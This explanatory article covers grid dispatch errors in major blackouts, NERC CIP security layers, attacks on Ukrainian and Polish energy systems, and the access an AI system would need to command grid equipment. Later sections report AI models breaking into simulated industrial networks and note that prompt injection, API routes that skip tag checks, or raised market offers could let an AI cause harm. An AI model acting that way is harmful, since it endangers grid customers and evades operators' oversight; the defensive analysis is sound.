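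In addition to the lost imports, the western part of the grid lost 10,900 MW of generation that tripped during the disturbance, bringing the total loss to nearly 20,000 MW. Operators and relays covered this by disconnecting about 17,000 MW of customers and 1,600 MW of pumps, together with roughly 2,000 MW of fast reserves. The frequency was back to normal within about 20 minutes.

Wind turbines accounted for about 40% of the generation that tripped. Small plants on distribution networks usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz, so they disconnected when generation was already short. Ride-through settings on newer inverters address this problem. The share of load disconnected also varied, from 3% in the Netherlands to 19% in Portugal, because national plans differed and some frequency meters had errors of up to 0.15 Hz. Since the frequency barely fell to 49 Hz, some relays never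 triggered.

Load shedding corrects a shortage of power but little else. It can't correct a surplus, which the north-eastern part of the grid had in 2006, when its frequency rose to about 51.4 Hz. It isn't designed to relieve an overloaded line. Disconnecting a feeder with a lot of rooftop solar makes a shortage worse if the feeder is exporting power. If a dispatcher opens a town's only breaker by mistake, load shedding doesn't help the town, because losing its demand raises the frequency slightly.

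### Switching orders, studies and a second person

A switching order is a written list of operations in sequence. For a line repair, it lists the breaker at each end, then the disconnectors and then the earthing switches, and the dispatcher records the time of each step. Typically one person writes the order and another checks it against the network diagram before any switching begins. The check catches a skipped step or a wrong breaker number, but it is less useful if both people use the same outdated diagram.

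Before approving the order, engineers run contingency analysis for the network conditions they expect during the work, with the line out of service. If the work moves to another time, or the day is hotter than forecast, as in the two-line example, someone has to repeat the study with current data, and the dispatcher has to be willing to postpone the work.

Dispatchers still direct some steps by telephoning a technician at the substation and naming the substation, the equipment and the operation. The technician repeats the instruction and acts only after the dispatcher confirms it. This catches mishearings, such as breaker 40 for breaker 14, but not the dispatcher's own mistakes. If the dispatcher asks for 14 when the job requires 40, the technician will repeat 14 and the dispatcher will confirm it.

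Training simulators let operators practise on a model of their own network. They matter most for emergencies. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that operators must be able to perform some emergency tasks that may never come up in their careers. NERC standard PER-005 requires transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and verify that their staff can carry them out. Practice also has to include failures of the tools. A major disturbance can produce hundreds or thousands of alarms, so an operator who has trained only with working alarms may assume the grid is fine when the alarm system has failed and shows none.

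### August 2003: the alarms that stopped

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario with an estimated 50 million people. The mistake was a failure to act rather than a disastrous command. Operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy didn't intervene because they didn't know they needed to.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy lost a generator called Eastlake 5 at 13:31 that day. The utility didn't routinely run contingency analyses, and it didn't run one after this loss. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in its EMS stalled while processing an alarm. The EMS had no separate alarm for this failure, so the operators stopped receiving alarms without knowing it.

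SCADA still collected valid readings, and operators could still open and close breakers, but they relied on alarms to know which of thousands of readings to look at. At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm software, and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, some screens took as long as 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but no alarms were coming in, and they didn't check with the control room.

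| Time | Line that tripped | Flow as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

Each of these lines had touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Relays correctly tripped the lines because of the resulting short circuits, and each trip moved more power onto the remaining lines. The network had violated the N-1 rule since the first of these trips, but no display in FirstEnergy's control room made that clear.

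Others outside the control room could have supplied the missing information. AEP, a neighbouring utility, had telephoned at 14:32 about an earlier brief trip of the Star–South Canton line, but the operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, MISO, received the breaker changes when Harding–Chamberlin tripped, but its software didn't link them to the loss of a line. Its state estimator was also not working properly, partly because of a line outage elsewhere in Ohio, and MISO couldn't fully identify the danger until 16:04. The Sammis–Star line tripped less than two minutes later, and within another five minutes the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

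An investigator named Silverstein said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customers in northern Ohio would have kept the event local. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually affected. But this judgement was made with hindsight, and an operator at the time would have had to black out many customers while the alarm screen showed nothing wrong.

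NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions by the people and organisations responsible for the alarm software and the trees, rather than to the software failure or a tree. That is fair, since FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees, monitored its alarm software and run contingency analysis. The task force asked for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Congress provided the legal basis in 2005, and NERC's standards became enforceable in the United States in 2007.

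### November 2006: a line opened for a ship

The European split began with a command that an authorised dispatcher sent deliberately and the equipment carried out correctly. A shipyard had asked the German transmission operator E.ON Netz to switch off both circuits of the high-voltage Conneforde–Diele line at 01:00 on 5 November so that a cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, could pass under it on its way down the river Ems. E.ON Netz and the neighbouring operators RWE TSO and TenneT studied the request, found that the grid would be heavily loaded but secure, and agreed to reduce the capacity for exports to the Netherlands during the outage.

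Then the shipyard asked to start the work three hours earlier, at 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON agreed provisionally on 3 November but didn't tell its neighbours until 19:00 on 4 November. By then, auction rules prevented them from reducing the exports. UCTE's account of the new study is inconsistent. It first describes a new analysis that found no violation of the N-1 rule, but later says E.ON considered a contingency analysis unnecessary and relied on judgement.

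The report is clearer about the last half hour. At 21:29, E.ON calculated the present flows and found that no limits were exceeded. It didn't calculate what would happen if another line failed after the switching, although its own rules required dispatchers to check this. RWE ran that calculation, but only for failures in its own network. All three companies agreed to go ahead, and by 21:39 both circuits were open.

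The switching added more than 600 MW to the line between E.ON's Landesbergen substation and RWE's Wehrendorf substation. The companies had different limits for the two ends of the line.

| Limit | E.ON's end | RWE's end |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal capacity of the line | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Alarm | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Relay trips the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

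E.ON's dispatchers didn't know the relay settings at RWE's end of the line when they judged the situation. RWE maintained that it had supplied them, most recently in 2003, and it mentioned them again in a telephone call that evening. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006), published within four weeks, criticised E.ON for overlooking the difference in settings. Investigators later found through simulations that losing either of two other lines would have pushed the current past 2,100 amperes. A contingency study would therefore have revealed the danger of the switching if it used RWE's relay setting, but might have missed it with a limit of 2,550 amperes.

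Changing the output of nearby power stations took at least 15 minutes. E.ON still had about 27 minutes in which it could have done so, but it assumed there was no immediate need. Under German rules, operators also had to try measures without direct costs, such as switching, before paying power stations to change their output. Shortly after 22:00 the flow rose by about another 100 MW, a normal variation for that time of night, and at 22:08 RWE asked for urgent action.

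E.ON's dispatchers connected two busbars at Landesbergen. They expected this to reduce the current on the line by about 80 amperes, but didn't simulate it. The current rose by 67 amperes. The relay at Wehrendorf tripped the line about two seconds later, and the grid began to split 15 seconds after that. More than 15 million households lost supply. UCTE does not count this last command among the causes, because the grid was already insecure, but it is still a clear example of a wrong command.

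Automatic actions also complicated the recovery. Wind farms in northern Germany disconnected when the frequency rose, which helped, but a few minutes later they reconnected automatically and added power to an area that already had too much. Some distribution companies restored customers without consulting their transmission operator while the frequency was still low. E.ON's first attempts to rejoin the parts failed. Its switching devices allowed a frequency difference of up to 0.5 Hz, but lines closed at a difference of about 0.3 Hz tripped again within seconds. A shorter line closed successfully at 0.18 Hz, and the whole grid was reconnected 38 minutes after the split.

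UCTE recommended regular online contingency analysis connected to the alarm system. E.ON, unlike most of the other operators, had no such automatic tool in its control centre. UCTE also wanted operators to simulate failures in neighbouring networks, test their planned remedies numerically and train together. At the time, operators did not commonly hold joint simulator exercises with their neighbours, and they didn't always train for disturbances that started outside their own networks. UCTE also recommended a platform that would show all operators the state of the whole system. Most of them had learned that the grid had broken into three parts only the day after it happened.

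### April 2025: too much voltage in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, and a small area of south-west France had brief disturbances, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. ENTSO-E (2026), the association that succeeded UCTE, published the findings of a 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators. The panel found no single cause and listed factors including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in generation and generator disconnections in Spain.

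Oscillations are swings of power back and forth between parts of a grid. Operators can often reduce them by sending less power over long distances or by connecting more lines to join the parts more tightly. According to published accounts of the Iberian blackout, operators took both measures, cutting exports to France and connecting more lines inside Spain. Both are reasonable responses to oscillations, but they also tend to raise the voltage.

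A high-voltage line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power because of its voltage, and it absorbs 3XI², where X is its reactance and I the current. A line that produces 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and has a reactance of 30 ohms absorbs 90 megavars at 1,000 amperes, so it draws a net 30 from the grid. At 500 amperes it absorbs only 22.5 and supplies a net 37.5. If operators connect a second identical line to share the original 1,000 amperes, each carries 500 amperes and together they supply 75 megavars. Unless other equipment absorbs this surplus, the voltage rises.

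A study that checked only for overloaded lines would have approved both measures, since both reduce the load on lines already in service. The error shows up only if the study also calculates voltage. The direction of the effect is well understood, but the collapse had so many interacting causes that it is harder to judge how much these commands contributed.

Automatic defences are poorly suited to this kind of failure. Protection disconnects generators when the voltage is too high. A generator that was absorbing reactive power stops doing so when it trips, and the lines that carried its output then carry less current. Both effects can push the voltage higher and trip the next generator. Once enough generators have tripped, the frequency falls and load shedding begins. But disconnecting customers further reduces the current in the lines, which can raise the voltage again.

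Small solar plants added to the problem. Manufacturers' data showed that many of these plants' inverters tripped on high voltage, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a reposted news article. It also notes that these inverters can be sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission voltage is within acceptable limits. An operator could therefore see a normal transmission reading while solar plants on local networks were close to disconnecting.

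The panel made 21 recommendations. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that, even with months to investigate, the panel couldn't fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout because Spain and Portugal had too few instruments that take precisely synchronised measurements. The publication lists more of these instruments and automatic detection of oscillations among the remedies. Ordinary SCADA readings, which arrive seconds apart, are too infrequent to track an oscillation that repeats every few seconds or faster.

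## How unauthorized commands are kept out

The dispatchers who opened the line over the Ems in 2006 were authorized to operate it, but utilities also need defences against people and programs that are not. An outsider trying to send a command would typically have to get past a boundary around the control network, then a controlled route for remote access, a login, limits on what that login may do, and sometimes a check on the command message itself. Logs and network monitoring help staff notice anyone who gets through.

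In the United States and much of Canada, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards require many of these layers. The number required depends on the size of the facility.

### High, medium and low impact

The CIP standards cover the bulk electric system, which is roughly the network at 100 kilovolts and above and the larger power stations connected to it. CIP-002 sorts the control systems of this network and its power stations by the harm their misuse could do. High-impact systems are those in the most important control centres, including those of reliability coordinators and large balancing authorities. Medium-impact systems include those at 500-kilovolt substations, at power stations of 1,500 MW or more, and in control centres that command at least 1,500 MW of generation. All other systems are low impact.

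High- and medium-impact systems face detailed technical requirements, while low-impact systems need only a short list of basic controls. Many of the medium-impact requirements apply only where outsiders could reach the equipment over a routable network, the kind the internet uses. A medium-impact substation whose only link to its control centre is an old serial line can therefore be exempt from them.

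### The electronic security perimeter

CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter, a boundary around the networked control equipment. Traffic may cross it only at designated access points, where the utility blocks every message it has no reason to permit. This implements the separation between Purdue levels that NIST recommends.

A planning engineer can look up yesterday's line loadings without sending any message into the control network. A server inside the perimeter sends a copy to a second server in a buffer zone, and the engineer reads the copy from the office network. Some utilities enforce this one-way flow with a hardware device called a data diode. A diode can't protect the link from the control centre to a substation, however, because commands have to travel inwards to the substation.

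The perimeter also does little about an intruder who is already inside, or one who takes over the firewall that forms it.

### Remote access, logins and vendors

Engineers and vendors' technicians sometimes have to connect to control equipment remotely, from home or from another country. Under CIP-005, their connection must end at an intermediate system, a computer outside the perimeter that opens a separate session to the equipment. Malicious software on a technician's laptop therefore has no direct path to an RTU.

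The technician must also log in with more than one factor, such as a password and a code from a separate device, so a stolen password is not enough. This rule covers remote access by people. A program that exchanges data with another program typically identifies itself with a stored key or certificate instead, and anyone who copies that key can pose as the program.

A user's role determines what they can do after login. One role may only read measurements, another may operate breakers within an area of responsibility, and a third may change relay settings. Assigned roles can go out of date when people change jobs. CIP-004 requires utilities to remove a departing employee's remote access within 24 hours, but it requires them to verify everyone's privileges only once every 15 months. A contractor who moved to another project could therefore keep an unneeded account for more than a year.

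Vendors are hard to manage because they need deep access to the equipment, often at short notice. Utilities must be able to see which vendor sessions are active and cut them off. Since April 2026, this requirement has also applied to low-impact systems. It doesn't cover a home inverter's connection to its manufacturer's cloud, which never crosses the utility's perimeter.

### Authenticating the command itself

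The layers so far control who can reach the equipment. In their original form, DNP3 and IEC 60870-5-104 provide no further check, so a substation device accepts any properly formed command that arrives. DNP3 secure authentication adds one. The control centre and the device share a secret key, K. When the device receives a command m, it replies with a challenge c, a number it has not used before. The control centre then returns

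tag = HMAC(K, c ‖ m)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes the key with the message to produce a tag, and c ‖ m means the challenge followed by the command. The device calculates the tag itself and carries out the command only if its result matches the tag it received. Someone without the key has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit tag correctly. Replaying a recording of an earlier command also fails, because the challenge has changed.

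IEC 62351, a family of security standards for the IEC's grid protocols, has a similar method for IEC 60870-5. It also covers encrypted links, role-based access, and the fast GOOSE messages between IEDs. Authentication matters more than encryption for commands, because an instruction to open a breaker is rarely secret but must be genuine. Encryption can also hinder monitoring, since monitoring software can't read messages it can't decrypt.

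Message authentication remains rare on older equipment, partly because many RTUs lack the processing power for it or have no software update that supports it, and utilities keep them for decades. Authentication also delays commands on old, slow links. On a radio link of 1,200 bits per second that uses ten bits for each byte, 60 extra bytes of challenge and reply take half a second, a quarter of the time AEMO allows for delivering a command. Utilities would also have to manage the keys. A utility with 500 substations and ten devices in each would have 5,000 keys to issue, renew and revoke, and a mistake could block a genuine command in an emergency.

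Protocol conversion also limits the benefit of authentication. If the substation gateway checks the control centre's tag and then sends its own command to the IED, the IED has to trust the gateway. An intruder who controls the gateway could send commands that pass the IED's check.

The CIP standards don't generally require utilities to authenticate commands between a control centre and a substation. They exempt the communication links between separate electronic security perimeters, and CIP-012, which protects data in transit, covers only monitoring data that control centres exchange with each other. A utility can therefore comply with the standards and still send breaker commands without authentication.

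### Logs and monitoring inside the perimeter

CIP-007 requires all high- and medium-impact systems to record successful and failed logins and signs of malicious software. Control centres in these two groups must normally keep the records for 90 days. The records are most useful when stored on a different machine, because an intruder who controls a device can often erase its log.

Inside the perimeter, sensors copy the messages passing through the network switches, and monitoring software compares them with the usual pattern. This works well on control networks because their traffic is repetitive. An RTU may exchange messages with the same two front-end computers for years, so a sudden message from a file server justifies an alarm. But maintenance also produces unusual traffic, and an alarm helps only if somebody investigates it.

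This layer is becoming mandatory. *FERC and the Office of Electric Reliability Priorities and Current Focus Areas* (Ramlatchan, 2026) lists the two orders, from June and August 2025, in which FERC approved CIP-015-1. The standard's implementation plan gives control centres until 1 October 2028 to comply, and the other medium-impact sites it covers until 1 October 2030. FERC also told NERC to extend monitoring to access control systems outside the perimeter. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the computer that manages logins could create a valid account without triggering any alarm inside the perimeter.

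| Layer | High and medium impact* | Low impact | Older equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | Mandatory | Basic limits on traffic | Common, since a firewall can stand in front of an old device |
| Intermediate system and multi-factor login | Mandatory for remote access by people | Not required | Possible without changing the device |
| Review of user privileges | Mandatory | Not required | Some devices have one password for everyone |
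| Control over vendor sessions | Mandatory | Mandatory since April 2026 | Possible without changing the device |
| Authentication of commands to substations | Not required | Not required | Rare |
| Login and event logs | Mandatory if the device can produce them | Not generally required | Often limited |
| Monitoring of internal traffic | Mandatory from 2028 or 2030 | Not required under CIP-015 | Possible with separate sensors |

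*For medium-impact systems, many of these requirements apply only if the equipment has a routable connection to the outside.

### The March 2026 revisions

On 19 March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards in Order No. 919, mainly to let utilities use virtualization, in which one physical server runs several simulated computers. The older standards assumed that each system ran on its own identifiable machine. The new ones also accommodate security models that rely less on a single perimeter. Virtualization is optional (FERC, 2026).

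The order took effect on 26 May 2026. The standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after the order took effect. Utilities can choose to comply earlier, at six, 12 or 18 months.

The revisions also change how utilities handle equipment that can't meet a requirement. Currently, a utility applies for an exception and explains what it will do instead. Under the new standards, it can decide for itself that a requirement exceeds a system's capability. This change covers the nine requirements that already allowed exceptions and six that didn't. Industry groups say equipment such as satellite clocks and door control panels needs exceptions. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, expects protection relays to need more exceptions as the standards require more advanced security.

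FERC accepted the change because approvals were slow and could delay security improvements. But it found that the standards did not expressly require utilities to take alternative measures, and that, outside audits, neither it nor NERC would know how many exceptions existed. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, collect reports from utilities that use the exception, and submit the totals to FERC each year. Until those reports arrive, there will be no reliable count of the devices that lack this nominally mandatory protection.

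On the same day, FERC approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens the rules for low-impact systems. It requires utilities to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic. FERC estimates that the standard affects 1,673 US organisations and will cost each of the 406 small ones about $34,000, including three years of paperwork.

### Why most DERs fall below the thresholds

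Federal law excludes local distribution from NERC's reliability standards, so a rooftop inverter on a low-voltage line is outside the CIP standards no matter how many others like it exist. Larger solar and wind plants can fall within them, and NERC had until May 2026 to identify which additional inverter-based plants must comply with its standards. Few of these additional plants approach 1,500 MW.

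An aggregator that commands 200,000 home batteries of 5 kW each controls 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. That is still below the medium-impact threshold for a control centre, and an aggregator that commands only home batteries may not have to register with NERC at all.

DERs do count when a registered company runs them alongside other generation. In the lessons from its 2025 audits, published with Ramlatchan's slides, FERC reminds companies to include DERs in each control centre's total. A centre that commands 1,200 MW of wind farms and 400 MW of DERs in the same interconnection exceeds the 1,500 MW threshold and becomes medium impact. FERC also warns that moving from low to medium impact affects the use of cloud services, because the current CIP standards limit how utilities can run medium- and high-impact systems in the cloud. A cloud-based DERMS could therefore face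 much stricter rules if its operator signed up enough customers to cross the threshold.

The thresholds also apply to each company separately. Five aggregators with 1,000 MW each could all fall below the thresholds while using the same vendor's software. An intruder who got into that vendor's systems might be able to reach all 5,000 MW.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, according to an alert that the US government's industrial security team issued two months later. They used the companies' own remote access and, the companies believed, legitimate login details obtained beforehand. The remote-access layer required only a password, so it gave little protection once somebody had stolen one.

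Staff restored power within several hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had working manual controls and the lines were undamaged. The control systems took much longer to recover, and all three companies were still operating under constraints when the US alert appeared.

The second attack came shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016 and cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv. Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator, put the loss at about 200 MW, around a fifth of the city's consumption at that hour. This time, malicious software sent the commands in standard telecontrol protocols. The intruders had already got past the network boundary, and the equipment could not distinguish their commands from an operator's. Message authentication might have stopped commands from an unapproved machine, but not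 from a compromised control server that held the keys.

Ukrenergo's staff switched to manual control and restored full supply in about 75 minutes. As in 2015, people at the substation could operate the equipment without the system the intruders had compromised.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large heat-and-power plant in Poland. The plant supplied heat to almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team.

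The intruders damaged RTUs at the substations of at least 30 farms, so the distribution operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska found that the intruders also had enough access to interrupt generation, but even losing all 30 farms wouldn't have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Remote access was again the first layer to fail. The farms' connections were open to the internet and accepted logins without a second factor. Many farms had divided their internal networks, but the intruders had administrator rights over the firewall between the parts. Much of the equipment behind it still had default passwords. Some operator computers did not, and the intruders tried and failed to log in to those and left them undamaged. The distribution operators' own networks had additional protection because the operators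 typically required farms to connect over serial links that carried only telecontrol messages.

At the large plant, security software blocked the program meant to destroy data on the organisation's computers. Suspicious activity there dated back to March, although investigators couldn't confirm that the same people were responsible for all of it. The usual CIP minimum of 90 days of logs would not have gone back that far.

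CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, first disclosed the attack on a second heat-and-power plant, which supplied about 50,000 residents. The intruders stopped a steam turbine and the system that treated its process water. Network separation had failed because the plant shared a private mobile network with other sites, including a wind farm, and the network's settings let any connected device contact any other. CERT Polska now advises organisations to isolate devices on such networks from each other and to treat any network they don't control as no more trustworthy than the internet.

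The plant's operators started recovery at about 7:30, roughly two and a half hours before the intruders' last activity in its network. They reset the affected controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity. But the reset erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

Contractors were working at the plant that day, so its staff initially blamed them for the shutdown and reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. Network logs later showed that the intruders had explored the plant's systems for about a week, the kind of activity internal monitoring should detect. The Record reports that the December attacks were formally attributed in July 2026 to Russia's Federal Security Service, although CERT Polska's follow-up didn't attribute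 the attack on the second plant.

NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident for 2025, according to RTO Insider (2026). Good defences could explain the low count, but so could misdiagnosis, since a utility can't report an attack that it has mistaken for a contractor's error.

Manual recovery worked in Ukraine and at the Polish plant because staff could reach the equipment. It would be far slower for customers' devices. If an intruder disabled the inverters in 100,000 homes, 100 technicians each repairing 20 a day would need 50 working days.

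### AI systems as intruders

An AI system could also carry out an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform against a well-defended utility. Two OpenAI models have since broken into a hardened office network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), but that network had no staff responding to alarms either.

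### A valid login and a wrong command

Access control can verify who sent a command but not whether the command is wise. If a utility gives an AI system its own certificate and permission to operate breakers in the northern part of the network, access control won't stop the system from opening one of the two parallel lines in the earlier example, even though the other line can't carry their combined flow.

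The firewall lets the message through because it comes from an approved machine. The sender's role permits the operation, and the substation accepts the authentication tag because the sending system holds the right key. The log correctly records who sent the command. Monitoring software detects only an approved program sending an ordinary message to a device it often contacts. The remaining line is overloaded even though every layer of security has worked.

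Multi-factor login and stronger keys wouldn't change this outcome or stop prompt injection, which also produces commands with valid credentials. A narrower role would limit the damage. If the utility let the system operate only the capacitor banks on ten feeders, the system couldn't open the transmission line, but it could still switch those capacitors at the wrong time.

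## The access an AI system would need to issue grid commands

To command grid equipment sensibly, an AI system would need a valid login, live measurements, a model of the network, tools for running studies on that model, and a way to submit commands. A utility can grant each of these separately. A program with only the measurements, model and study tools could study the grid but not operate a switch. If it had only a login and a way to submit commands, it could open a breaker but couldn't work out what would happen next.

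### Live measurements

The simplest source of grid measurements is usually the historian, the database where a utility stores readings from its control system. Historians collect readings in DNP3 and other protocols, and programs can fetch them through a web interface or a continuous feed, as Anderson, Stephan and McDermott explain in *Enabling Data Exchange and Data Integration with the Common Information Model* (2022). An AI system that reads the historian doesn't need to exchange messages with a substation. A system at another company could receive measurements over ICCP, but only those listed in the bilateral table. The utility can also send a one-way copy of the data to a server outside the control network.

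A copy of grid data can be out of date. If a line with a 600 MW limit was carrying 590 MW five minutes ago and carries 660 MW now, an AI system using a five-minute-old copy will miss the overload. At a 2026 conference panel, a speaker from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, warned that stale data could lead to invalid answers and, at worst, cascading failures. PNNL therefore wants data to be guaranteed fresh, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of the panel by an executive at the software company OATI.

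### A network model

Measurements can show that a line is overloaded, but to work out which generator to turn down, an AI system also needs a model of how the lines and substations connect and of each line's impedance and capacity. The EMS contains such a model, but vendors describe the same equipment differently. Anderson and colleagues point out that an overhead line is a "Line" in one company's EMS, an "AC Line" in a common planning program and a "Line Section" in another company's ADMS.

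The Common Information Model (CIM) is a shared vocabulary for this equipment. It defines what a line or a transformer is, which properties it has and how it relates to other equipment. It doesn't contain any utility's actual network. A utility selects the parts of CIM it needs and uses them to export a description of its own network, usually as a file that other programs can read.

CIM also gives each piece of equipment a permanent identifier. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a switch is named NORTHSUB-115KV-BAY01-031 in one program and NSB115031 in another, but has the same identifier in both. An AI system that studies a switch in one program and commands it through another needs this shared identifier, because without it the system could command the wrong switch.

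CIM doesn't replace a telecontrol protocol. According to BSI's *Energy management system application program interface*, it covers SCADA only as far as simulation and communication between control centres require. In Khuhro's account of the panel, PNNL's speaker said that language models invent CIM categories and sometimes write database queries in the wrong language.

### Study tools

With a network model, an AI system can test a remedy before proposing it, but it should use a power-flow solver, the program that computes voltages and flows, for the calculations. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three language models were given the data for a standard 118-location test network and asked for the flows. Without a solver, the models were wrong by an average of 54 to 99 MW per line. When they called a solver, the average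 error fell below 0.003 MW.

Developers increasingly make this connection with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models call other programs. A developer writes a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it accepts. The language model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the program behind the tool runs and returns the result. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes 34 such tools for the simulation software at RTE, the French transmission operator. Some modify a network model, and others run power flows or N-1 studies. The server stores the modified network between calls, so the language model can disconnect a line in one step and study the result in the next.

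Picault and Goubet propose giving each user only the tools that suit their job. Someone in grid operations, for example, would not get the tools that planners use to change the network's structure.

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built a similar system for distribution networks. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) lists 36 tools, including ones that add capacitor banks and move a voltage regulator's tap anywhere from −16 to +16. These tools change only a simulated feeder. But if a developer connected the tap tool to an ADMS, the language model could move a real tap with the same request. To find out what an AI system can do, a utility therefore has to check which program each tool connects to.

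A solver makes the numbers more reliable, but its output still needs checking. In one run of GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), the solver reported success even though the listed generation was 374 MW less than the load. The AI system flagged the mismatch and recommended checking the data.

A solver doesn't choose the remedy either. Rojas and colleagues also had an AI system try to repair 39 simulated scenarios, most of them failures such as overloads and bad voltages, with a solver testing each attempt. It fully repaired 17, including eight of 13 on a network with 14 locations but only three of 13 on one with 57. Newer models may do better than the one it used, GPT-4o from 2024, but real transmission networks have thousands of locations.

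### Ways to submit a command

An AI system that can operate a mouse and keyboard could issue commands through the dispatcher's display. Its commands would go through the same software checks as a person's, but the two-step confirmation would no longer make a person check each command before sending it.

A programming interface to the EMS or ADMS is faster than operating its screens and less prone to misplaced clicks. The software's checks on tags and areas of responsibility apply only to commands that enter before those checks run, so an AI system whose commands enter later can bypass a tag that would have stopped a dispatcher. A DERMS interface usually accepts a limit for a whole group of devices instead of a command to one breaker.

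An AI system could also change which power stations run by acting through dispatch and market software. In the earlier example of a city with a distant power station at $20 per megawatt-hour and a local one at $50, an AI system working for the distant station's owner could raise the station's offer to $60. Dispatch would then move production to the local station, up to that station's capacity. The AI system would need only the owner's market login, not access to the system operator's control software.

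Some utilities may not have to build a connection, because their grid software already includes AI. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* separates grid software with AI in its core functions from software that connects to an outside AI platform, though the laboratory relied on vendors' claims and didn't test them. Built-in AI is part of a product that can already send commands, so the utility has to find out whether the vendor lets the AI component send them.

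### An account with permission

An AI system should have its own account. If it uses a dispatcher's login, the log records its commands under the dispatcher's name, and cutting off the AI system also locks out the dispatcher. With a separate account, the utility could, for example, let the AI system read measurements everywhere, draft commands for the northern area, and send them only to the capacitor banks on ten feeders.

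Permission to draft commands and permission to release them have to be separate. Otherwise, a system that the utility intended only for drafting could release its own drafts.

### One overloaded line at five degrees of authority

The line in the earlier example carries 660 MW against a limit of 600 MW. Assume that the line can safely carry this load for 30 minutes and that operators have two remedies.

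The first is redispatch, which lowers the output of a power station at the sending end and raises the output of one near the customers. Each megawatt moved reduces the flow on this line by only 0.4 MW, because the rest was flowing along other paths. Removing 60 MW therefore requires moving 60 / 0.4 = 150 MW. If the second station costs $30 more per megawatt-hour, this adds $4,500 an hour.

The second is switching. Opening a breaker between two busbars diverts 80 MW to other lines at no cost, but leaves a town dependent on a single line.

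| Degree of authority | Added access | Remaining human step |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Live measurements | Find and study a remedy, then send the commands |
| Recommend | Network model and study tools | Decide, and enter the commands |
| Draft | Permission to prepare commands but not release them | Check and release each command |
| Act within preset limits | Permission to release certain commands up to a fixed size | Set the limits in advance and decide anything beyond them |
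| Act in closed loop | Permission to release any command in its area, repeatedly | Supervise, and stop the system if necessary |

With read access, the system reports the overload, perhaps before the operator notices it. At the next degree of access, it studies both remedies and recommends redispatch, because the switching would leave the town dependent on a single line. The operator still types in the new outputs. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI agents to utilities, designed its control-room assistant this way. A diagram in *From Generative to Agentic* (Wang, 2026) shows the agent making recommendations, operators taking control actions by hand, and automated controls on a separate path.

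When the AI system drafts commands, the operator only has to release the setpoints already on the screen. This saves time and prevents typing errors, but it also makes careless approval easier. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* shows an alarm tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that displays yes-or-no prompts, including whether to redispatch. Checking a 150 MW redispatch takes minutes, but an operator can approve it in a second by pressing Y. An operator who has approved the last 200 drafts without finding a mistake may not check the next one carefully.

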